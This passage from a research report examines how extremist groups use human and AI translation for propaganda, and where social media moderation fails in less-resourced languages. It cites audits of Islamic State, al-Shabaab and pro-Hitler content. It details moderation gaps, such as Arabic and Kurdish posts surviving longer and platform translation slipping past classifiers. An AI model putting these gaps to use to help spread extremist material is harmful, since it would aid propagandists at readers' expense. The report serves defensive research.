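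The Wikipedia entry *Voice of Khorasan* dates the magazine's first Tajik edition to 29 March 2024, a week after the attack. If that date is right, the edition came too late to have played a part, and the editors were using the attention that the attack had brought them.

### How *Voice of Khurasan* stopped and resumed

Ingram examined all 46 issues of the English magazine published between January 2022 and June 2025, coding each article, advertisement and statement by theme and type of appeal. The number of issues per year is an unusually clear record of the outlet's capacity. The table also includes two later issues.

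| Period | Issues | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 | Al-Azaim expands into more languages |
| 2023 | 12 | Twelve international plots linked to the branch |
| 2024 | 11 | Moscow attack in March, websites taken down in June |
| 2025 | 4 | Media officials arrested in May |
| January to April 2026 | 2 | Publication resumes on 31 January |

Until March 2025 an issue appeared almost every month. Ingram attributes the decline since then to the cumulative effect of counter-terrorism operations. In mid-2024 police coordinated by Europol removed websites, including some used for translation and distribution. In May 2025 Pakistan arrested Sultan Aziz Azam, the branch's spokesman and a senior figure at Al-Azaim, and other media workers were arrested around the same time.

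The dates fit gradual pressure on the magazine better than a single decisive event. After the websites came down, the magazine kept nearly its usual pace for the rest of 2024. It then missed April 2025, before Azam's arrest on 16 May, a date given in Aaj News' *Arrest of Daesh-K spokesperson dealt major blow to group*. Issue 46 came out on 13 June, four weeks after the arrest. Aaj News, summarising a report by United Nations monitors, wrote that major propaganda platforms including the magazine had been "shut down", but the magazine had only been suspended.

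Ingram's study appeared on 30 January 2026, and Counter Extremism Project researchers recorded issue 47 the next day, ending a gap of seven and a half months. According to the Counter Extremism Project, issue 48 followed on 21 April. It celebrated the attack on Bondi Beach in Australia and condemned the Taliban and the governments of China and Turkey. Two issues in four months was well short of the old pace, but the wider operation was working again. The Counter Extremism Project also noted that in February Al-Azaim posted the same appeal for donations on channels in English, Pashto, Russian and Tajik. By July The Soufan Center's *Islamic State Khorasan Remains a Persistent Adversary as It Continues to Adapt* (2026) described the branch as flourishing online and still translating its propaganda into several languages.

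### Whether translation was the bottleneck

Al-Azaim's bad year suggests that the outlet could still translate but had lost people who could write new material. *Al-Azaim Media Foundation's Future Trajectory Amid Declining Propaganda Output on Social Media* (Basit and Mok, 2025) found that its recent output consisted of translations and recirculated old material, with no fresh commentary even on the war between Iran and Israel, an event important to its readers. If translators had been the scarce resource, translations should have dried up first.

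Distribution suffered too. Two websites that collected and spread the material had disappeared, and a social media company had acted against the group's encrypted channels, so several channels had to migrate and rebuild. Supporters worried about whom they could safely contact. None of these problems has much to do with language. Basit and Mok give no counts of translated and original items, so their account shows the order of the failures more clearly than the size of each loss.

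Thakkar's comparison of two supporter websites also suggests that distribution mattered more than translation. Both had translators, but repeated takedowns drove Islamic State's multilingual archive off the open web. The Islamic Translation Centre's site, which did much the same work for al-Qaeda, had stayed up since June 2021.

Translation did hold some groups back. Thakkar names language barriers and a lack of skilled people among the obstacles to a global network, and al-Qaeda published little outside Arabic, English and French for years before its volunteers organised. The constraint eased quickly once somebody gave them a website and instructions. Organising would not have produced translators for languages with few sympathisers, and software could make the most difference in those languages.

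A language service can also depend on very few people. Basit and Mok report that the branch's Turkish channels stopped in 2025, the year in which Turkey announced the arrest of Ozgur Altun, an alleged senior operative involved in propaganda. They do not tie the stoppage to that one arrest, but a channel that relies on a couple of people who can write Turkish will stop when police find them. Translation software cannot replace an editor with standing in the movement, but it could let somebody who speaks no Turkish keep a Turkish channel supplied with old material until a new editor takes over.

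Even where groups managed to translate their material, there is little evidence of how much the translations achieved. Thakkar notes that only a fraction of India's more than 160 million Muslims had responded to al-Qaeda's ideology, and that its South Asian branch had carried out no significant attack in India since its founding in 2014. Speeches in ten Indian languages had not changed that by late 2022. In September 2026 GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described jihadist networks in India switching from long Urdu texts about Kashmir to short videos in Hindi and regional languages.

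## Documented uses of AI translation by extremists

There is little public evidence of extremists translating with AI, because a competent machine translation looks like any other text and the people who post one rarely explain how they made it. More of the evidence concerns video than text, because synthetic faces, cloned voices and automatic subtitles are easier to spot. Almost all of it dates from 2024 or later.

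### From possible risk to reported practice

In 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation launched by the UN in 2016 that alerts platforms to terrorist content, collected 5,000 AI-made items from online spaces used by terrorists and violent extremists. Its *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* describes them as a fraction of such material on the internet. The collection shows that extremists had begun experimenting with AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release. It does not show how common AI was, because nobody counted the ordinary propaganda in the same places.

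The analysts judged that extremists mainly used AI to speed up work people were already doing. They listed translation only as a possible use, saying a group could translate a text into many languages after publication and overwhelm the reviewers who check posts by hand. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm Shattering Threat*, also found few signs that terrorists were exploiting generative AI, and thought this unsurprising because the tools had only recently become widely available.

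By late 2025 researchers were reporting that extremists already used AI translation. Klepper (2025), in *Making nightmares into reality*, reports that the SITE Intelligence Group, which tracks extremists online, had found Islamic State using AI to translate messages quickly into several languages. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, monitored the group's channels and found supporters translating text with chatbots, often without acknowledging it. They believe that official Islamic State media bodies have also used generative AI for translation.

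*Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online extremism, also describes younger jihadist supporters embracing AI-generated content. Harmouch (2026), in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*, summarises a July 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which argued that AI makes existing terrorist tactics cheaper, faster and easier without necessarily creating a new kind of terrorism. Translation fits that description well, since jihadist groups already had volunteers doing it.

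These accounts establish that extremists use AI translation, and the finding is more believable because Broekaert and Clarke reached it separately from SITE. None of the accounts gives the number of texts translated, the languages involved or the number of readers. Research on ordinary political propaganda has found something similar. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who make propaganda in India and people who counter it in Taiwan, found that AI saved effort in communicating across languages.

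### One Islamic State editorial with English subtitles

The best-described case is a video with English subtitles that Bolpagni found on 6 May 2025 on Islamic State's self-run chat server. The original came from Al-Battar, a supporter outlet that once translated issues of *Dabiq* into Arabic. Since February 2024, Al-Battar had produced more than seventy videos, roughly one a week, in which a narrator reads the editorial of the newsletter *al-Naba* in Arabic over a picture of the cover. This one covered issue 493. The user who shared the English version said in a comment that a free speech-recognition model from OpenAI had transcribed and translated the narration, and that the producer had turned the result into subtitles.

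The producer needed no translator or studio, and the video carried no outlet's logo. Bolpagni took it to be the producer's first. The same day, another user praised the quality of the translation and welcomed the use of AI to spread the group's material. Nobody independent checked the subtitles. The editorial covered religious and military matters, and Bolpagni notes that the model makes mistakes on specialised subjects.

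The video's audience is hard to establish. Most users of the chat server were already supporters or sympathisers. Bolpagni warns that such videos could easily spread to Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but does not report that this one did. Supporter outlets were already translating official material into English by hand, so the subtitles may have given English readers a new format for a text they could have found anyway.

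Bolpagni documents AI subtitles on one of more than seventy recitations. If the method had been as useful to the movement as it was easy, dozens more would probably have appeared within months. They may exist, and a follow-up count of the same series would be simple.

### AI newsreaders

Synthetic newsreaders came earlier and attracted more attention. After the Moscow concert hall attack in March 2024, a supporter posted a video bulletin with AI-generated presenters on the same server. On 17 May 2024 a similar bulletin claimed an attack in the Afghan province of Bamiyan, and another later that month announced a bombing in Kandahar. Bolpagni attributes the Afghan bulletins to Islamic State Khorasan itself, while Broekaert and Clarke attribute them to one of its supporters. An official outlet's use of AI would suggest that the leadership approved of it.

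Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported in 2025 that videos with AI newsreaders had appeared in English and other languages as part of an effort to recruit in the West. If software translates the script, an AI newsreader can read it in a language that none of the propagandists speak. None of the reports gives viewing figures for the bulletins.

The videos also started an argument among supporters. Some asked whether Muslims could use tools that unbelievers had built and trained, and whether an artificial human face broke the religious ban on imitating God's creation. Later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently because of the second objection. That objection does not apply to translated text, so supporters who dislike AI images may still accept AI translation.

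### Guidance in extremist publications

Islamic State supporters received advice about AI before most of these cases came to light. In August 2023 Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet that specialises in technology and security, published an article on how to use ChatGPT without being exposed. In April 2025 it published another guide to AI tools and their privacy risks. Both focused on the danger to the user.

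The Khorasan branch was the first part of Islamic State to give such advice under its own name. In June 2025 the technology page of *Voice of Khurasan* declared the use of AI an individual religious duty for every Muslim. The media arm soon retracted that ruling as a mistake but left the rest of the article in circulation. Some researchers attribute the retraction to mockery from other jihadists. The technology page in the magazine's next issue was also about AI.

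The articles mention translation only in passing. A list of permitted uses of AI includes media campaigns and translating Islamic State material, with no detail on either. It also includes asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke think the articles show a shallow grasp of the technology. They ran one passage praising AI through a detection tool, which rated it entirely machine-written.

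The number of issues fell sharply in 2025 despite the endorsement. Arrests and lost websites caused much of the fall, and AI tools evidently did not make up for them.

Individual supporters have gone further than the official advice. One wrote on a pro-Islamic State website in November 2025 that ease of use was one of AI's best features and urged others to make it part of their operations. According to Klepper, members of the US Congress heard that Islamic State and al-Qaeda had both held AI workshops. By April 2026, Broekaert and Clarke found, users of Islamic State's main chat server were discussing models that run on a person's own computer. A company that hosts a model can refuse to translate violent text or report the user, but it cannot do either when users run the model themselves.

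### Translation in the UN's 2026 reports

The UN team that monitors al-Qaeda and Islamic State for the Security Council reported in February 2026 that terrorist groups had used AI-enhanced translation services to reach audiences in multiple languages quickly. Sympathisers then amplified the main messages and added context. This account appears in an annex on propaganda to the *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), which covers 23 June to 15 December 2025.

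The team gave no example, figure or language. It relies on information from UN member states, so its claim probably reflects several governments' intelligence, but readers cannot check it. Elsewhere in the report, the team judged that terrorists had become more proficient with AI, mainly in propaganda, but that this "did not represent a step change in capability".

The same annex describes al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, JNIM, setting up separate channels with messages tailored to local people in languages such as Bambara, which is widely spoken in Mali. The team does not connect these channels with AI, although they are the kind of expansion that people fear from machine translation. JNIM recruits in Mali, so it has its own Bambara speakers.

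Two other UN summaries from 2026 mention AI but not translation. The United Nations' *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da'esh's Expansive, Adaptive Network* (2026) reports that a senior counter-terrorism official warned the Security Council in August about Islamic State's use of AI. *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), a UN news summary carried by Global Issues, lists AI among the emerging trends in a September study of terrorist propaganda.

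The monitoring team's next report covers the period to 9 June 2026. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* summarises it without mentioning AI or translation, but the summary focuses on Asian security and China's interests, so the full report may still discuss AI or translation.

### Hitler's speeches in English

The case with by far the largest known audience involves Adolf Hitler's speeches rather than jihadist material. During 2024, users of X, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram posted hundreds of videos of the speeches with AI-made English audio. ISD's *Content glorifying Hitler surges online amid growing historical revisionism* (2024) describes these videos.

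ISD reported that posts glorifying Hitler, casting doubt on facts about his intentions, or featuring English versions of his speeches drew more than 50 million views across the four platforms in 2024. This total is too high as a measure of AI translation because it is not limited to posts with translated speeches. The analysts also gave figures for some of the AI-translated posts.

| Platform | AI-translated posts measured | Views | Status when ISD reported |
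|---|---|---|---|
| X | One post from February 2024, a 1935 speech | 7.9 million | Still available |
| YouTube | Seven videos posted in 2024 | 6.9 million | Similar videos available, some with educational disclaimers |
| Instagram | One of more than 140 short videos | 4.9 million | Similar videos available without warnings |
| TikTok | One short clip | 548,000 | Removed, along with all others ISD identified |

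These ten posts had about 20 million views between them, or two-fifths of ISD's total if it includes them all. The analysts found hundreds of such videos, so the full audience for AI-translated speeches was larger. View counts include repeat plays and people who scrolled past, so the number of people who listened to a speech was much smaller than either figure.

English translations of Hitler's speeches have been in print since the 1940s. AI added spoken versions, some in an imitation of Hitler's voice, which could be played over archive footage or cut into clips of 20 to 30 seconds. Some users nevertheless treated the new versions as a revelation. One X post claimed that nobody had translated the speeches because people would have seen that Hitler was right. Commenters asked for more translations to "correct" history.

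On YouTube, a video of a 1922 Hitler speech drew 1.2 million views and more than 16,000 comments, over half of which seemed to praise it, despite a disclaimer describing the video as educational. This is the closest any of the cases comes to showing an effect on the audience, but the evidence is weak because people who already admired Hitler were probably more likely to comment, and there was only about one comment for every 75 views.

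ISD did not compare these videos with similar ones that had German audio and subtitles, so the share of the audience that came from translation is unknown. Other factors raised views. The commentator Tucker Carlson broadcast an interview with a revisionist podcaster on 2 September 2024, and pro-Hitler posts multiplied afterwards. X's recommendation system also contributed. After an analyst's account opened or bookmarked several pro-Nazi posts, ten of the first 19 posts in its feed praised Nazis, featured Hitler or were openly antisemitic.

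A lack of language coverage cannot explain why so much of this stayed up, because the audio was in English, the language in which platforms have the most reviewers and training data, and some captions stated that the speaker was Hitler. TikTok removed every video that ISD identified, although many had already reached large audiences. It also blocked three of the four search terms the analysts tried, such as Nazi salutes, and sent users to material on the Holocaust. Instagram showed warnings for two of the terms, and X and YouTube did neither.

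ISD suggests that detection may have failed, the rules may have been unclear, or platforms may have misapplied their exemptions for educational and newsworthy content. Those exemptions are hard to apply because documentaries use the same footage, and a digital fingerprint of the pictures would catch history programmes as well as propaganda. A reviewer has to judge why somebody posted the speech, and even a perfect translation would not settle that. These videos support the view that, at least in English, platforms' rules and their willingness to act limit moderation more than language does.

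### Arabic posts that outlast English ones

Bolpagni observed that Arabic posts survived longer, which suggests that language does affect the moderation of Islamic State material. On several platforms, supporters got past moderation simply by posting in Arabic. Arabic is far from a low-resource language, so weaker moderation in Arabic would suggest even weaker moderation in smaller languages.

Bolpagni does not report how many posts the monitors followed in each language, how long each stayed up or whether the posts were otherwise alike. English posts may disappear faster because more users report them, or because different kinds of accounts share them. Researchers could test this by following the same al-Naba editorials in both languages from the hour they are posted.

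Translating a video into English can increase its total views even if moderation is stronger in English. Suppose an Arabic video gets 100 views an hour and stays up for 48 hours, while its English version gets 300 an hour and stays up for ten. The English version adds 3,000 views to the Arabic version's 4,800, because posting it did not get the Arabic version removed sooner.

That changes if moderators use the English video to find the Arabic one. A subtitled copy has the same footage as the original, so a reviewer who identifies the English version can add a fingerprint that catches both. If that happened after ten hours, the Arabic video would have had 1,000 views and the two together 4,000, fewer than the Arabic video would have had if it had never been translated. Whether translation into a well-moderated language helps propagandists therefore depends partly on whether platforms search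 for other versions of the videos they remove.

### Translation that platforms supply

Extremists no longer have to translate a post for speakers of other languages to read it. Facebook and X translate posts for their users, so someone can read an Arabic post in English without its author knowing. YouTube and Meta can also dub some videos into other languages automatically.

Translation by platforms could help extremists more than translating for themselves. Platforms apply English-language moderation to an English version that a supporter posts. But when a platform translates an Arabic post for an English speaker, the stored post is still in Arabic, and the platform may have checked it only with its Arabic classifier and Arabic-speaking reviewers.

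A platform can close that gap more easily than most because it already has the translation. It can run its English classifier on the translated text before showing it, and withhold the translation if the score is high. It can also refuse to dub videos from accounts with earlier violations. These checks take little computation compared with producing the translation.

In all the cases above, the people who posted the material translated it themselves, so the cases don't show whether platforms' own translation spreads extremist posts. Only the platforms have the data to answer that. They would need to count how many views of removed terrorist posts came from people reading a translation, and in which languages. If translated views make up a large share, studies that look only at what extremists publish underestimate its reach.

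### Output before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site began using AI on a known date, which let the researchers measure what AI did for the propagandists. The site's journalists were fictional. Ordinary news made it look real, while its operators used it to plant false stories, including one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts.

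Until September 2023 the operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from a hyperpartisan American site and the Russian broadcaster RT. From 20 September they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, many from Fox News and others from Russian state media, which it also translated into English. The researchers could date the change because the articles' wording suddenly became original and because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes to them.

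Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. Daily output after the change was 2.4 times its level in a busier period earlier in the year. They used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the change, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects after the change.

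They then tested whether the extra volume had made the site less persuasive. A sample of 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it, and rated how far they agreed with each article's main claim. Articles from both periods increased agreement substantially. The older articles increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

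Translation was only one of several things that changed that month. The model also chose stories, rewrote them and gave them a political slant, and the researchers could not rule out other changes inside the operation. The study therefore shows that an AI-assisted process can produce more articles without making them less convincing, but not how much of the increase came from translation. The experiment measured the views of people who were given an article to read, so it does not show how many ordinary readers the additional articles reached.

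The result may apply only partly to jihadist outlets. DC Weekly needed a lot of plausible filler, which AI produces easily, whereas Al-Azaim in 2025 was short of original writers and safe channels.

### The case for scepticism

Broekaert and Clarke argue that terrorism analysts too readily assume that extremists adopt technology quickly and to devastating effect while the authorities lag behind. Predictions about terrorists' use of augmented and virtual reality, for example, did not match what Islamic State later adopted. Its supporters usually experiment first, often clumsily, and official outlets endorse a tool after it has proved useful. If that pattern holds, the subtitled video and the magazine's muddled advice are early steps that may or may not lead further.

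They accept that supporters use AI to translate and that this removes a delay, but they find little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda and translation have enlarged audiences, improved recruitment or led more people to violence. They judge that AI makes the worst scenarios worse but only moderately increases the severity of more likely ones, such as propaganda. Marcus Fowler, a former CIA agent whom Klepper interviewed, likewise described the more sophisticated uses as "aspirational" for militant groups.

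The absence of evidence is less significant than it may seem, because hardly anyone has measured the audiences. Among these sources, only ISD did, and it found millions of views. Broekaert and Clarke also warn against complacency, because even if a few more translations might win over only a handful of people, that can be enough for an attack, and small savings of effort can add up. They think Islamic State or its supporters are highly likely to use networks of automated accounts to promote AI-generated content on a large scale.

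The evidence so far supports the sceptics, but it does not show what happens in languages where a group has few or no volunteers. Every well-described case involves English or a language the group could already write.

### Frequency and recruitment

Case reports cannot show how often extremists use AI translation. Analysts see only the channels they can enter and write about what is new or striking, so they probably report the first subtitled video but not later ones. Many supporters do not admit to using chatbots, so the total could be many times the number of known cases. Better translations also make AI use harder to detect, because clumsy wording was one of the few clues. A sudden rise in the number of languages or the speed of release would be a more reliable sign, provided that researchers had measured both beforehand.

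Effects on recruitment are even harder to detect. A researcher would have to know that a recruit read a particular text, that the recruit could not have read it in another language, and that software had translated it. Police and courts sometimes learn the first two from seized phones, but could seldom tell whether a volunteer or a machine had translated the text.

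## Audits of terrorist content left online in under-resourced languages

Outside researchers can find what platforms fail to remove by searching live sites for posts that openly support terrorist groups, then recording how long the posts stay up and how many people see them. ISD has done the most detailed audits, studying Facebook in East African languages from 2020 to 2022 and Islamic State's wider online network in the winter of 2025–26.

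### Al-Shabaab's branded videos, 2020–2022

*Under-Moderated, Unhinged and Ubiquitous* (Ayad, Harrasy and Abdullah A, 2022) describes two years spent monitoring supporters of Islamic State and of al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia. In mid-2020 the researchers reported 150 accounts to Facebook, which removed them. The networks then re-formed, and by June 2022 the researchers had found 30 public pages posing as news outlets or media personalities in Somali, Swahili and Arabic. Together the pages had 39,488 followers, and the researchers linked another 445 profiles to them.

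In two years the pages posted 850 videos and drew about 450,000 views, or roughly 530 a video. A few posts got far more. One page put the audio of a speech by al-Shabaab's leader over a map of Somalia, and the post got 88,000 views in six days. Facebook acted almost six months after the upload, too late to prevent most of the exposure.

Facebook treated al-Shabaab and Islamic State differently in the same languages. The researchers found official al-Shabaab videos in Somali, Swahili and Amharic that carried the logo of the group's media arm, and the oldest two had been online for six years. Five users had posted the same official assassination video. Facebook put a warning about violent images on some copies and left them up, so a moderator or an automated system had recognised the violence but not the group. By contrast, supporters who ran Somali-language pages for Islamic State had to hide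 its logos to keep their videos online.

If language had been the main obstacle, Somali posts for both groups should have survived equally well. The contrast suggests that Facebook could recognise Islamic State's branding but not al-Shabaab's. Ayad and colleagues could not establish whether the companies' shared database held fingerprints of al-Shabaab's videos. They also cite a *Time* report that Facebook let reviewers approve a video after 15 seconds if its title, transcript and comments looked innocent. Official al-Shabaab videos open with the same message and logo, so a reviewer who knew these could have identified the videos in that time. Better translation would have done little to help catch them.

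Machine translation could have made more difference to written posts. The 445 profiles published 5,509 posts, and the researchers used a short list of keywords to select 600 from Swahili-language accounts. Of these, 168 called for violence and 106 declared other Muslims to be unbelievers. Keywords linked to militant groups turn up more extreme posts than a random selection would, so the 28% that called for violence is not representative of all 5,509 posts. At least 3% of the total did call for violence, and a reviewer who could not read Swahili would have needed a translation to recognise those posts.

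Supporters were already translating the Islamic State's Arabic material into Swahili and Somali, and three of the six Islamic State pages existed for that purpose. Their audiences were small. The main page of one translation outlet drew about 8,400 views for 28 videos.

### What the leaked Facebook documents revealed

Facebook's own staff had already described some of the same gaps. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to American regulators and Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained redacted copies. According to a Reuters investigation republished by TechCentral, Facebook's users then posted in more than 160 languages, but the company had native-speaking reviewers for more than 70 and software to detect hate speech in more than 50. Its rules were not available in about half of the 110 or more languages in which it offered menus.

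In 2020 Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages. Employees noted in 2021 that it also lacked classifiers for problematic posts in Urdu and Pashto. Facebook replied that it had since added hate-speech detection in Amharic, Oromo and Urdu, but not in Pashto. It said it decided where to use AI based on each country's market size and risks.

Poor translation also made it harder for users to report posts. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported on a research note from January 2021, months before the Taliban took power. According to the note, Facebook had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, and its Pashto term for "hate speech" seemed wrong. Facebook's rules were not available in Pashto or Dari either. A platform without a classifier depends on users to report posts, so these gaps made the lack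 of a classifier more harmful.

*Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, reports that Facebook's Arabic moderators were mostly Moroccan, had to judge posts in some 30 dialects and at times relied on Google Translate. They also wrongly flagged many harmless Arabic posts as terrorist content.

The documents are strong evidence of Facebook's coverage at the time, because the company confirmed much of it. But they mostly concern hate speech and misinformation, not terrorist content, and they are five or six years old.

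### Islamic State's network at the start of 2026

*Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026) reports a newer and wider audit. Over a month between December 2025 and January 2026, ISD's analysts searched for terms linked to Islamic State, found accounts that supported it, and mapped the users who engaged with them. They stopped at about 500 accounts, channels and websites, of which 350 were on Facebook, 50 each on TikTok and Instagram, and the rest on messaging services and the open web. The analysts chose to stop at 350 on Facebook, and Ayad believes the real network is much larger.

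The Facebook accounts posted in Arabic, Pashto, Bengali, Amharic, Somali and Swahili, but Ayad does not say how many used each language. The most striking examples are in Bengali. One supporter with more than 13,000 followers posted eight clips from official Islamic State videos in a month and drew 359,000 views. That is about 45,000 views a clip, more than three times the number of followers, so shares or Facebook's recommendations probably brought the clips to people who did not follow the account. A video of an elderly suicide bomber drew 71,000 views in 18 hours.

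These figures are far above the 530 views per video in the East African audit, but they are not comparable because they come from one successful account, while the audit's figure is an average across 30 pages. Bengali also has more than 200 million speakers, several times as many as Somali, so a Bengali clip could draw more views even if Facebook moderated both languages equally well.

Ayad found that Bengali accounts had the highest engagement on unaltered Islamic State videos and appeared to face less moderation than accounts in other languages. Yet Facebook told Reuters in 2021 that it had introduced a Bengali hate-speech classifier in 2020 and another for violence and incitement in 2021. If those classifiers were still running in 2026, Facebook had at least some Bengali moderation software, but text classifiers can miss an execution video with a bland caption, and their scores have little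 effect if nobody acts on them.

A Telegram channel promoted by a Bengali Facebook account posted 389 old Islamic State videos with Bengali subtitles between December 2025 and February 2026, more than four a day. Translation software could explain that pace, but volunteers could also have subtitled the videos over several years and uploaded them together. Ayad does not say which.

The Knights of Translation, an alliance that translates Islamic State material into many languages, appeared to run two Kurdish accounts on TikTok, with more than 3,000 and 800 followers. Two other linked outlets also posted in Kurdish. Ayad concludes that the accounts seemed to have survived because they used Kurdish instead of Arabic or English. The case is the clearest suggestion in the audit that translating propaganda into a less-moderated language protects it, but this rests on four accounts.

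Other large numbers need careful interpretation. The biggest channel in the sample, on Telegram, had about 287,000 subscribers and presented Islamic State's claims as ordinary news. But its operators had taken over an existing channel about the life of a married Muslim couple, and many of the subscribers had presumably signed up for that content.

### Whether the old tools would be enough

McCafferty identified 158 openly pro-Islamic State accounts that were still on Facebook in March. Sixty-two used pictures of the group's fighters as their profile image, and 45 showed weapons. The accounts had an average of 2,378 followers, and one had 35,000. Several used well-known hashtags and slogans, which made their posts easy to find.

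From 2016, the largest platforms worked steadily against Islamic State and pushed most of its supporters onto Telegram and smaller services. McCafferty argues that companies only need to reapply the methods that worked then, mainly hash matching against the shared database. Software that recognises logos could also help.

Much of the ISD evidence supports McCafferty, although Ayad concludes that platforms must rethink their tools and tactics. The eight Bengali clips came from official videos, and analysts found other videos on Facebook with the group's branding visible. Hash matching should catch many of these copies in any language if the software can handle short clips and added subtitles.

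Hash matching would still miss some of the material. A Bengali outlet with more than 7,300 followers made its own video from a recording of a dead Islamic State spokesman condemning elections, and the video drew 17,000 views. The Kurdish accounts republished translated newsletter articles. Moderators need language skills or translation to find posts like these. Judging by the views Ayad reports, the recycled official footage reached many more people, so reapplying the old tools would probably reduce exposure most. After that, newly translated material would make up a larger share of what remained.

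Supporters who return are a harder problem for McCafferty's proposal. Many keep backup accounts and tell followers about them before a platform acts. In the East African study, one supporter controlled 11 accounts under the same name. Platforms can use hash matching to remove each copy of a video, but they also have to recognise the people behind repeat accounts. Ayad recommends more expert staff to track them, especially in less profitable languages, and joint operations across platforms, like those Europol coordinated in 2019 and 2024.

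How researchers find accounts also affects the argument. Simple searches for Islamic State's terms find supporters who use those terms openly and miss more careful ones, so an audit built on such searches will tend to show that supporters make little effort to hide. The table compares the three samples.

| Audit | Period | Accounts examined | How researchers found them | Accounts counted by language |
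|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayad and colleagues | 2020–2022 | 30 Facebook pages and 445 profiles | Through militants' news outlets and linked profiles | Swahili profiles only (126) |
| Ayad | December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500, of which 350 on Facebook | Keyword searches, then linked users | None on Facebook |
| McCafferty | January 2026 | 158 on Facebook | Not described | None |

The two 2026 samples may contain some of the same accounts, so their follower totals cannot be added together.

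### Why the gaps persist

Interviews with people who build and run moderation systems help explain the audits. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, covers Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. It draws on interviews with 69 people, including moderators and company staff, discussions with 39 language-technology experts, and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on the same languages, four of them at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Neither study measured terrorist content, but both describe the systems meant to catch it.

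Classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are scarce in these languages. Academics who tried to collect more told Shahid and colleagues that platforms had cut off access to public posts. Companies instead used machine-translated text, old dictionaries and, for Quechua, outdated Bible translations.

The way models process words adds to the shortage. Software first cuts words into pieces, usually the letter sequences that occur most often in the training text. This works well for English, but Quechua builds long words out of meaningful parts, and the software often cuts them in the wrong places. The single word *rimanqakuma*, for example, means "they will definitely speak". One Quechua linguist reported much better results after splitting words according to Quechua grammar. More data alone would not fix this problem, although a good translation into English would avoid the need for a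 Quechua classifier.

Companies tend to assume that anyone who speaks a language can moderate all of its varieties. Contractors in Kenya hired mostly Kenyans to review Swahili, partly to avoid visa rules, so they had few Tanzanian reviewers. Tunisian moderators received posts from the Gulf. Translation software also handles some varieties worse than others. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate was better at an older form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English that young Kenyans use, than at the current one.

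Even a perfect translation can lose some meanings. During the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, people used the Swahili word for "spots" to incite hatred. By the 2022 election, a Tanzanian researcher said, they had switched to a phrase from a popular song that means "I am not told what to do". A moderator in another country who read that phrase in English would see nothing wrong with it.

Many Tamil speakers write Tamil in Latin letters, partly because Tamil keyboards are hard to find, and switch to English within a sentence. Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, give the example "super-a-irukku", which describes something as great. Language-detection software often misidentifies such posts as English. A platform that relies on it may then run an English classifier on Tamil words or skip translation as unnecessary.

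Former and current employees said that companies invest where they make money. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its worldwide misinformation budget on the United States, which had about 10% of its users. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each item, which is little time to question an odd translation. The moderators' training usually lasted two weeks and relied largely on Western examples.

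Researchers in these regions have built datasets and tools that companies rarely adopt. Small firms said that large companies wanted their work only if it was free. When the Quechua linguist's group contacted Google, Google proposed that they work as volunteers. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site, assigns moderators to posts from their own country and relies little on software. It has only about three million users, so its example does not show that a platform with billions could do the same.

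### Translation inside the moderation system

Platforms already use translation to cover some of these gaps. A representative of one company told Elswah and colleagues that the company had machine-translated some Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Moderators sometimes received English translations of Tamil posts without being told the original language, so they could not allow for the software's weaknesses in Tamil or pass a doubtful post to a Tamil speaker.

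Some Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua what a platform would probably remove in Spanish. They were ordinary users, but extremists who can write Quechua or translate into it could do the same. The interviews took place between March 2024 and April 2025, and translation of low-resource languages has improved a great deal since then. Better software would correct some of the errors moderators described, but it would not end the practice of hiding the original language.

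In the survey, 58% of Tamil speakers reported that platforms had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 42% of Quechua speakers, 41% of Maghrebi Arabic speakers and 22% of Swahili speakers. Tamil and Swahili are both low-resource languages with about 80 million speakers each, so low-resource status alone does not predict how much a platform removes. Partner organisations recruited the respondents, who were frequent users and could not always know whether a removal was a mistake.

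Removals of Tamil content also show that platforms can enforce rules against a designated group in a low-resource language. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, which fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, have been defunct since 2009, but some governments and platforms still list them as terrorists. Users told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms had taken down newspaper clippings from the 1980s that mentioned the group, and one described the removal of a poster in Tamil. Facebook, by contrast, left al-Shabaab's official videos online for years. Together, the two cases suggest that enforcement depends mostly on which groups a platform has taught its systems to recognise.

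### How far translation helps outside analysts

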